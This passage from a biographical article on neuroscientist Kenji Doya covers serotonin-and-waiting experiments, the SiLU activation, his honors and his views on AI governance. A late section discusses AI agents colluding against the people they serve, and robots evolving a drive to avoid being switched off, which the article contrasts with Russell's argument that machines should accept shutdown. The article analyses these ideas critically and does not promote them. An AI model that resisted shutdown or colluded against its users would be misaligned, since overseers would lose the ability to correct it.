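| 75% | 1 | 4, 6 or 8 s | 12.26 s | 14.48 s |
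| 75% | 1 | 2, 6 or 10 s | 13.51 s | 18.05 s |
| 75% | 1 | 10 s | 17.55 s | 19.40 s |

Stimulation lengthened the wait when food was likely but not when it was unlikely. The result for the 50% condition is less certain, because only three mice took part and the small increase fell just short of statistical significance. Blue light made no difference in the ordinary mice. The effect was also much larger when the mice could not predict the timing. With an average delay of six seconds, stimulation lengthened the wait by 12% when the delay was fixed and by 34% when it ranged from 2 to 10 seconds.

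These results help to rule out the simpler explanation that serotonin keeps an animal at the hole longer by slowing its movements. *Serotonergic neurons signal reward and punishment on multiple timescales*, a 2015 paper from another group, mentions the possibility that serotonin slows movement, but if that explained the longer waits, stimulation should have prolonged the wait at 25% as well.

### Trouble for the discount factor

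These results are also hard to reconcile with Doya's own hypothesis. At the start of a wait, a reward of size r that comes with probability p after k steps is worth p × r × γᵏ. Raising the discount factor γ multiplies this value by the same amount whatever p and r are. One pellet at 75% and three pellets at 25% have the same expected size, 0.75 pellets, and the delay was three seconds in both cases. If stimulation only raised γ, it should have helped about equally in both, but it helped only with one pellet at 75%. Miyazaki and colleagues acknowledged that simple discounting does not easily explain their results.

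They proposed instead that serotonin raises an animal's confidence that the reward will come. A waiting mouse doesn't know whether it is in a trial with food. It starts from a prior probability p, and the longer it waits, the less likely food becomes. Write F(t) for the probability that food would have arrived by time t if it were coming at all. By Bayes' rule, the mouse's belief at time t should be

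P(food | none yet) = p·(1 − F(t)) / [ p·(1 − F(t)) + (1 − p) ].

In one of the team's examples, the mouse expects food after about 3 seconds, with a standard deviation of 2 seconds. If it starts out 75% sure that food is coming, its belief should fall to 17% after 6 seconds without food. If stimulation makes it 95% sure at the start, its belief should still be 56% at that point.

The equation also explains the effect of timing. Suppose a mouse gives up when its belief reaches 10%. With a bell-shaped expectation around an average delay μ, it leaves at about μ + 1.8σ if its belief started at 75%, and at about μ + 2.5σ if it started at 95%. The extra wait of about 0.7σ grows with the uncertainty σ but doesn't depend on the average delay, which is roughly what the mice did.

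The model's explanation for the effect of probability is much weaker. To reproduce the effect, the team assumed that serotonin increases confidence more when confidence is already high. In the model, stimulation turns a prior p into p + p² − p³, which raises 75% to 89% but 25% only to 30%. The team listed this assumption among the model's arbitrary ones.

Miyazaki and colleagues saw a possible link to depression. Drugs that raise serotonin often work better with psychotherapy, and the researchers suggested that the drugs' effect may depend on the patient expecting things to improve, just as the effect of stimulation depended on the mouse expecting food. This is an analogy for now, because their experiment involved neither these drugs nor a model of depression.

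Some evidence still supports the original hypothesis. In a 2008 paper listed in OIST's *Publications*, Nicolas Schweighofer, Doya and colleagues reported that people with low serotonin discounted delayed rewards more steeply. The mouse experiments show that serotonin neurons can make an animal wait longer for a likely reward, but not that the brain stores a discount factor and uses serotonin to set it.

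### Where in the brain the effect arises

In *Serotonergic projections to the orbitofrontal and medial prefrontal cortices differentially modulate waiting* (2020), Miyazaki, Miyazaki and colleagues shone the light on the ends of the nerve fibers in one region at a time to find out which of the dorsal raphe's many targets matter. They tested three regions with five mice each: the orbitofrontal cortex, which is involved in predicting outcomes; the medial prefrontal cortex, which helps with timing; and the nucleus accumbens, part of the striatum. Every mouse also had an optical fiber above the dorsal raphe for comparison. The chance of food was always 75%.

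| Place of stimulation | 6 s | 4, 6 or 8 s | 2, 6 or 10 s | 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dorsal raphe (in the orbitofrontal group) | +13% | +20% | +35% | +12% |
| Orbitofrontal cortex | +12% | +14% | +21% | +11% |
| Medial prefrontal cortex | +1% | +7% | +12% | +1% |
| Nucleus accumbens | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are increases in waiting time. For fixed delays, stimulating the orbitofrontal cortex alone increased waiting about as much as stimulating the source. Stimulating the medial prefrontal cortex increased waiting only when the timing was uncertain. In separate mice, the team checked that the light released serotonin in all three regions, so the zeros for the nucleus accumbens don't mean that the method failed there.

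Those zeros seem to conflict with a study by Xu and colleagues, who found that serotonin in the nucleus accumbens made mice choose a larger, later reward over a smaller, immediate one. Miyazaki and colleagues suggested that choosing to wait and waiting depend on different circuits. If so, "patience" covers at least two abilities, and a single discount factor would describe neither well.

They extended their Bayesian model by giving the two cortical regions separate estimates of when food would come, and mixing the resulting beliefs in a ratio of 80 to 20. The extended model fits the waiting times well. But it has a separate timing uncertainty for each region in each condition, eight in all, so a good fit is weak evidence that the two regions work this way. The team called for recordings from both regions during stimulation, which would be a better test.

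Doya later conjectured, in *Serotonergic modulation of cognitive computations* (Doya, Miyazaki and Miyazaki, 2021), that serotonin signals available time and resources. An animal with plenty of time can look further ahead, explore more, plan more carefully and learn more gradually. The review also includes a finding that fits poorly with gradual learning: when Iigaya and colleagues stimulated serotonin neurons in mice, learning became faster after long pauses between trials. Doya and colleagues conceded that many observations don't fit the conjecture. It covers so many kinds of behavior that it will be hard to refute as a whole, though its individual predictions can be tested.

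The unit has continued these experiments. *The differential effect of optogenetic serotonergic manipulation on sustained motor actions* (Taira, Miyazaki and colleagues, 2024) compared waiting with repeated lever-pressing to see whether serotonin supports persistence as well as patience, and found that it affects the two differently.

### A function from Tetris

The unit's most widely used idea is probably a short formula. Each unit in a neural network adds up its inputs to get a number x and passes x through an activation function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, which outputs x if x is positive and 0 otherwise. Elfwing, Uchibe and Doya (2017), in *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a smooth alternative, the SiLU:

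f(x) = x · σ(x),  with σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

For large positive x, σ(x) is nearly 1, so the output is nearly x. For large negative x, the output is nearly 0. In between, the curve dips to about −0.28 near x = −1.28 before it rises. Elfwing and Uchibe were at ATR by then, so this was joint work between Doya's two institutes.

They also used the slope of this curve as a second activation function, the dSiLU. Its formula is σ(x)·(1 + x·(1 − σ(x))), which also appears in the follow-up *Online Meta-learning by Parallel Algorithm Competition* (2017). It looks like the ordinary S-shaped curve but is steeper and overshoots slightly at both ends.

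Small networks of dSiLU units set new records on Tetris with a 10 × 10 board and on SZ-Tetris, a version with only the two zigzag pieces. A deeper network with both kinds of units then outperformed DQN, the best-known deep reinforcement learning program of the time, on Atari video games. The Atari agent also learned by a different method from DQN, so we can't tell from that result how much the new units contributed.

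Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel had mentioned x·σ(x) in a 2016 paper on a related function, and later in 2017 Google researchers found it through an automated search and named their adjustable version "swish". According to *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), a survey of 400 activation functions, the SiLU was first used for Tetris and later worked well on standard image-recognition tasks. Many large language models, including Meta's Llama family, now use it in a component called SwiGLU, which multiplies one signal by the SiLU of another. Doya's group deserves credit for naming and testing the function early in reinforcement learning, but not for its spread.

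### Keeping track of what you can't hear

Besides reinforcement learning, the unit focuses on dynamic Bayesian inference. This means estimating the state of the world by predicting how it will change and correcting the prediction when new evidence arrives. A person crossing a dark room does this when they estimate their position by counting steps and correct the estimate when they touch a wall.

Akihiro Funamizu, Bernd Kuhn and Doya looked for this process in mice. OIST announced their paper, *Neural substrate of dynamic Bayesian inference in the cerebral cortex*, in September 2016. The mice walked toward a reward in a virtual environment made of sound, which sometimes cut out. They licked more as they got closer, even during the silences, so they must have been tracking the distance. The researchers imaged neurons in the posterior parietal cortex and a neighboring area, and could estimate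 the distance from the neurons' activity while the sound was off. The estimate improved when the sound came back. Silencing the parietal cortex disturbed the licking, which suggests that the mice were using this information.

### The unit in 2026

Doya still leads the Neural Computation Unit, 22 years after it began. His entry in the grant database of Japan's National Institute of Informatics, *DOYA Kenji*, also lists him as a researcher at ATR in 2025, long after he stopped heading a department there.

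His main current project grows out of the work on inference. "Unified Theory of Prediction and Action" runs from 2023 to 2028 under Takuya Isomura of the research institute RIKEN, and Doya leads a part of it on the sensory and motor cortex. The cortex has a similar layered structure throughout, yet its back half mostly handles perception and its front half mostly handles action. Doya's proposal is that the two halves do nearly the same calculation. To perceive, a brain can update its belief b about the state s of the world:

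b(s′) ∝ P(o | s′) · Σₛ P(s′ | s) · b(s),

where o is the latest observation and s′ the new state. To act, it needs to know how desirable each state is. In a certain class of control problems, the desirability z follows

z(s) = e^(−c(s)) · Σₛ′ P(s′ | s) · z(s′),

where c(s) is the cost of being in state s. Both equations multiply a sum over possible transitions by a factor for the state itself. In the first, that factor is how well the state fits the evidence, and the calculation runs forward in time. In the second, it is how cheap the state is, and the calculation runs backward from the goal. Engineers have known simple cases of this duality since the 1960s. Whether cortical circuits exploit it is an open question. Doya (2022), in *Elucidation of the Mathematical Basis and Neural Mechanisms of Multi-layer Representation Learning*, describes one way to look for an answer: imaging several layers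 of a mouse's cortex at once while it senses and makes tiny movements of a lever.

Two other projects involve simulating whole brains. Brain/MINDS 2.0 (2024 to 2030) is a national program that aims to build "digital brains", computer models based on anatomical and activity data, and to use them to study brain function and disease. The other project (2023 to 2026) uses Fugaku, a supercomputer in Kobe, for data assimilation, a technique weather forecasters use to keep a simulation close to reality by continually correcting it with measurements. Doya had worked on a small version of the problem in San Diego, when he fitted a model to the voltage of a single lobster neuron. In 2023 he and his collaborators published a simulation, run partly on Fugaku, that connected a model of the cortex, basal ganglia, cerebellum and thalamus to a model of a mouse's muscles and skeleton.

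The newest project, on optical quantum computing, runs from 2026 to 2031. Optical quantum computers calculate with quantum states of light. The project is a departure from the rest of his work, and OIST lists it without describing the unit's role.

Doya's 2025 papers are on other subjects. He and Yukako Yamane, with others, released OptiNiSt, software for analyzing images of neural activity, which should be useful for the cortex experiments. He and two colleagues used information theory to analyze how football teams play. Experiments for the unified theory were still under way in 2026, and he was developing AI tools to support them.

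## What roles and honors has he held, and what has he said about AI?

ATR lists Doya as an action editor at two leading journals in the field, *Neural Networks* from 1993 and *Neural Computation* from 1997. An action editor finds experts to review each assigned paper, weighs their reports, and judges whether the journal should publish it. Doya started at *Neural Networks* two years after his doctorate, while he was still a postdoctoral researcher in San Diego. The journal publishes research on both brains and machines, and is the official journal of the International Neural Network Society (INNS) and its European and Japanese counterparts.

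From 2008 to 2021, Doya was co-editor in chief of *Neural Networks* with DeLiang Wang of Ohio State University. Editors in chief recruit action editors, assign them submissions, plan special issues and are responsible for final decisions, so the role gave Doya some influence over what the field counted as good work. He also published his "adaptive neural oscillator" there in 1989, his metalearning theory in 2002 and, during his term as editor, the SiLU paper in 2018. Journals normally ask another editor to handle an editor's own paper.

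### Courses, societies and conferences

Doya directed Japan's Neuro-Informatics Summer School from 1999 to 2003. According to INNS, he started the Okinawa Computational Neuroscience Course as its chief organizer when he moved to Okinawa in 2004. He has helped run it since. The course brings together young theorists who need to learn some biology and young experimenters who need to learn modeling. In 2023 he put two textbooks online, *Brain Computation: A Hands-on Guidebook* and *Introduction to Scientific Computing*.

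He has held many posts in scientific societies. Most of the dates below come from the CV at INNS.

| Organization or event | Doya's role | Years |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese Neural Network Society (JNNS) | Board member | 1999–2002, since 2008 |
| | Vice president | 2001–2002 |
| | President | 2023–2024 |
| INNS | Board member | 2009–2011, 2021–2026 |
| Japan Neuroscience Society | Program chair, annual meeting | 2010 |
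| | Board member | since 2017 |
| | President, annual meeting (Neuro2022) | 2022 |
| International Brain Initiative | Co-chair, data standards and sharing group | 2020–2023 |
| Italian Institute of Technology | Member, scientific technical committee | 2012–2019 |
| ICONIP, a conference on neural information processing | Program co-chair | 2007, 2016 |
| | General chair | 2025 |

Sources give different dates for Doya's vice presidency of JNNS. OIST's profile page and INNS both give 2001–2002, but a 2022 CV from OIST gives 1999–2002. Doya's first period on the society's board was also 1999–2002, so the CV probably combines the two posts.

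The International Brain Initiative connects large national brain research programs. Its data group worked on the problem that laboratories can't easily combine their results when they record brain activity in incompatible formats. Doya had a direct interest in this because the "digital brains" his unit helps build need data from many laboratories.

As president of Neuro2022, he brought Japan's main neuroscience meeting to Okinawa. ICONIP followed at OIST itself on 20–24 November 2025, according to OIST's *Annual Report FY2025 Doya Unit* (2026). Doya and six others edited the 11-volume proceedings. He has also served on the board of the Asia Pacific Neural Network Society, according to SCAI's *Kenji Doya, Neural Computation Unit*.

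### Honors

JNNS gave Doya its best paper award four times between 2000 and 2006. In 2007, he received two broader honors. The Japan Society for the Promotion of Science (JSPS) Prize goes to younger researchers for outstanding original work. The Brain Science Foundation's Tsukahara Memorial Award is for brain research and commemorates a physiologist who studied how connections between neurons change. Given the date, both honors probably recognized his work at ATR on how the brain learns from reward.

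In April 2012 Japan's education and science ministry awarded Doya its Commendation for Science and Technology, which recognizes notable results in research and development. In July 2013 the International Neural Network Society (INNS) appointed him to its College of Fellows, an honorary rank for major contributors to the field.

His best-known international honor is the 2018 Donald O. Hebb Award, which INNS gives for "outstanding achievements in biological learning". Hebb was a Canadian psychologist who proposed in 1949 that the connection between two neurons strengthens when one repeatedly helps to make the other fire. Doya received the award at a congress in Rio de Janeiro, according to OIST's *Prof. Kenji Doya Awarded Donald O. Hebb Award* (2018). Other winners include Andrew Barto, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Doya thanked his laboratory and called OIST's flexible internal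 funding "essential" for starting new projects. He also picked five highlights of his research for the announcement, all of them experiments on rats or mice.

Two awards for long-term achievement came in 2019, the Academic Award from JNNS and the Outstanding Achievement Award from the Asia Pacific society.

In March 2026 the Tateishi Science and Technology Foundation chose Doya for its ninth Tateishi Special Prize. The prize commemorates Kazuma Tateishi, who founded the electronics company OMRON, and Takao Tateishi, the foundation's first chairman. It goes to engineers whose work serves "harmony between humans and machines". OIST reports three reasons for the choice:

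- Doya advanced the theory of reinforcement learning, which lets machines acquire new behaviors in the physical world.
- He used that theory to explain how the brain learns, and so helped to create a field between neuroscience and information engineering.
- He trained researchers through interdisciplinary courses and built up an international research center at OIST.

Doya said he was grateful for the recognition of research "that we began at OIST", but the work behind the first reason for that recognition began earlier, during his years at ATR. The foundation scheduled the ceremony and a lecture for October 2026 in Kyoto, but there seems to be no public report yet that they took place.

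Several of these honors came from societies Doya had served. He had sat on the board of INNS and was editing its journal when he won the Hebb Award, and Wang, his co-editor, had recommended him for it. I don't think this counts against the award, because in a field this small the people best able to judge someone's work are often colleagues. But the prizes from JSPS, the Brain Science Foundation, the ministry and the Tateishi foundation are more independent evidence of his standing.

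### A national program on AI and the brain

In July 2016 Doya won funding for a five-year national program called "Correspondence and Fusion of Artificial Intelligence and Brain Science". The grant scheme funds teams at several institutions to work on a common theme. Doya organized the program and led one of its projects, on how layered networks in brains and machines learn to represent the world. He had organized an earlier program of the same kind, on prediction and decision making, from 2011.

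According to NII, the AI program's grants supported the 2018 and 2020 experiments on serotonin and waiting, and the SiLU paper. NII also lists the Japanese edition of *The Deep Learning Revolution*, a history of the field by Terrence Sejnowski, Doya's former mentor at the Salk Institute. Doya supervised the translation, which appeared in 2019.

The program assumed that AI still has much to learn from the brain. But Andrew Lampinen, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, writes that so far "AI has not been strongly influenced by neuroscience", despite many people's efforts. His comment appears in the abstracts that CiNet (2026), a brain research center in Osaka, published for an October 2026 conference. Doya can point to reinforcement learning, which drew heavily on studies of how animals predict rewards, but that influence is decades old. The SiLU fits Lampinen's view better, because it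 came from a statistical model called the restricted Boltzmann machine, not from recordings from animals.

### Can robots find their own goals?

For an exhibition on AI and art at OIST, Doya's team staged an experiment called "Can Robots Find Their Own Goals?" with smartphones on wheels. The organizers thought the question mattered for art. OIST's *Putting the Art in Artificial Intelligence* explains that a drawing a chimpanzee makes to get a banana doesn't count as art, and by the same reasoning a machine that only pursues its programmer's goal isn't an artist. In Nautilus' *Waiting for the Robot Rembrandt*, the organizers claimed that machines had already generated their own goals, and cited Doya's robots as the example.

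Doya wrote two texts about the experiment for the exhibition's archive in 2019. In *Toward evolutionary and developmental intelligence* (2019), he and Tadahiro Taniguchi proposed a research program to build AI that evolves and develops by interacting with an environment.

Whether the robots' goals were really their own is open to doubt. In the unit's earlier colony of battery-seeking robots, a robot that ran out of power was eliminated, and well-charged robots had a better chance of passing on their "genes". The researchers had decided that energy would matter, and evolution only set how rewarding the sight of a battery or another robot would be. One could reply that natural selection did much the same to animals, and that a hungry rat still has goals of its own. That seems right to me, but it makes the claim a modest one, because evolving an attraction to batteries is a long way from wanting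 to draw.

### How to keep such machines in check

Doya addressed the need to control machines that can acquire goals in *Social impact and governance of AI and neurotechnologies* (Doya, Ema and colleagues, 2022). The paper grew out of an online symposium in October 2020, and he wrote it with Arisa Ema, Hiroaki Kitano, Masamichi Sakagami and Stuart Russell. They didn't sign separate parts, but it's reasonable to treat the argument in the part on "autonomy and sociality" as mainly Doya's, because it starts from his own robots and he returned to its themes in a lecture hosted by MIAI (2023), a French AI institute.

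Doya argues that machines that set their own goals might make discoveries and start new industries. They might also have unpredictable side effects, or go wrong under certain settings, much as people develop psychiatric disorders. He sees exploitation by extremists as the most immediate danger. But he notes that humans, "arguably the most dangerous species on this planet", have found ways to limit the damage they do. Elections and the separation of powers restrain rulers, antitrust laws restrain companies, and peer review catches scientists' errors.

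Doya wants to apply the same methods to AI. He thinks that no single program should have unlimited control, and that there should be several open-source programs with overlapping abilities. Different kinds of AI agents should also explain their answers and check one another's work in committees. Identical agents could exchange their internal activity, but a mixed group that includes humans needs a language everyone can understand.

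He also makes an argument based on brain research. In some imaging studies, people who favored equal shares had a larger and more active amygdala, an evolutionarily old structure, while selfish people had a well-developed prefrontal cortex. The paper infers that concern for others evolved before advanced planning, and suggests building sensitivity to others into the core software of AI agents. This is the weakest step, because differences between living people are little evidence of the order in which abilities evolved. An engineer could also accept the suggestion without the argument about the amygdala.

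A more practical problem with the proposal for open-source committees is that extremists would get the programs too, and nobody could take the copies back. This matters most if extremists are the most immediate danger. Committees also work only if their members make different mistakes, but agents from different developers may share much of their training data. The agents could also cooperate against the people they serve. The paper requires human participation in all but routine decisions but doesn't explain how to guarantee it as the number of AI agents grows.

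The co-authors are best known for different ideas. Kitano wants AI to make a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize by 2050. Russell proposes that a machine's only goal should be to satisfy human preferences, and that it should remain uncertain what they are. Suppose a plan has an 80% chance of benefiting its user by 10 and a 20% chance of harming them by 20. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average. Asking first is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the user will veto the plan if it's bad. The machine therefore has a reason to let people stop it or switch it off. This argument depends on the user judging correctly, and the approach gets much harder to apply when billions of people want different things.

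Doya and colleagues call the two approaches "rather orthogonal" and suggest combining them, but I think they conflict more than that. Doya's robots evolved a drive to survive, which the paper describes as avoiding being "discharged or switched off", while Russell's machine is supposed to accept being switched off. Anyone who wants to combine the two has to explain which motive takes priority.

### From "open intelligence" to monopoly

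In 2023 Doya published a two-page article in Japanese, "Neuroscience and open intelligence", in the *Journal of the Robotics Society of Japan*. "Open" probably refers to the real world, where robots meet situations nobody planned for. He has returned to that subject since, speaking about learning in the physical world at a construction robotics symposium in October 2025 and about a "symbiotic society" of humans and AI agents in February 2026.

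His fullest recent statement on AI is the abstract of "Toward more natural artificial intelligence", a talk scheduled for 5 October 2026 at the same conference as Lampinen's. Doya grants that large language models have superhuman knowledge and skill with words and code, but says that they need huge amounts of data and computation, and that robotics companies still present folding a towel or opening a door as a cutting-edge achievement. He wants AI that learns from less data, adapts in real time and has "evolvable goals".

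The brain runs on about 20 watts, which adds up to about 3,500 kilowatt-hours over twenty years, far less than it takes to train a large model. But the comparison is less one-sided than it looks, because millions of people can use a model that a company trains once, while every child has to learn from the beginning. The brain's figure also excludes the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with.

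Doya's criticism of the industry is new. He writes that companies offer services free or below cost to capture a market, then use their dominance to raise money, and that the resulting race harms the environment and society. The 2022 paper expressed less concern about energy, noting that data centers' worldwide consumption had leveled off over the previous decade. His remedy in 2026 includes "practices to avoid harms from monopoly", consistent with his earlier argument against concentrated power. But he also blames competition for the damage, and breaking up a dominant company could add competitors to the race. Open-source models might ease this problem, since developers who share a model don't each have to train their own.
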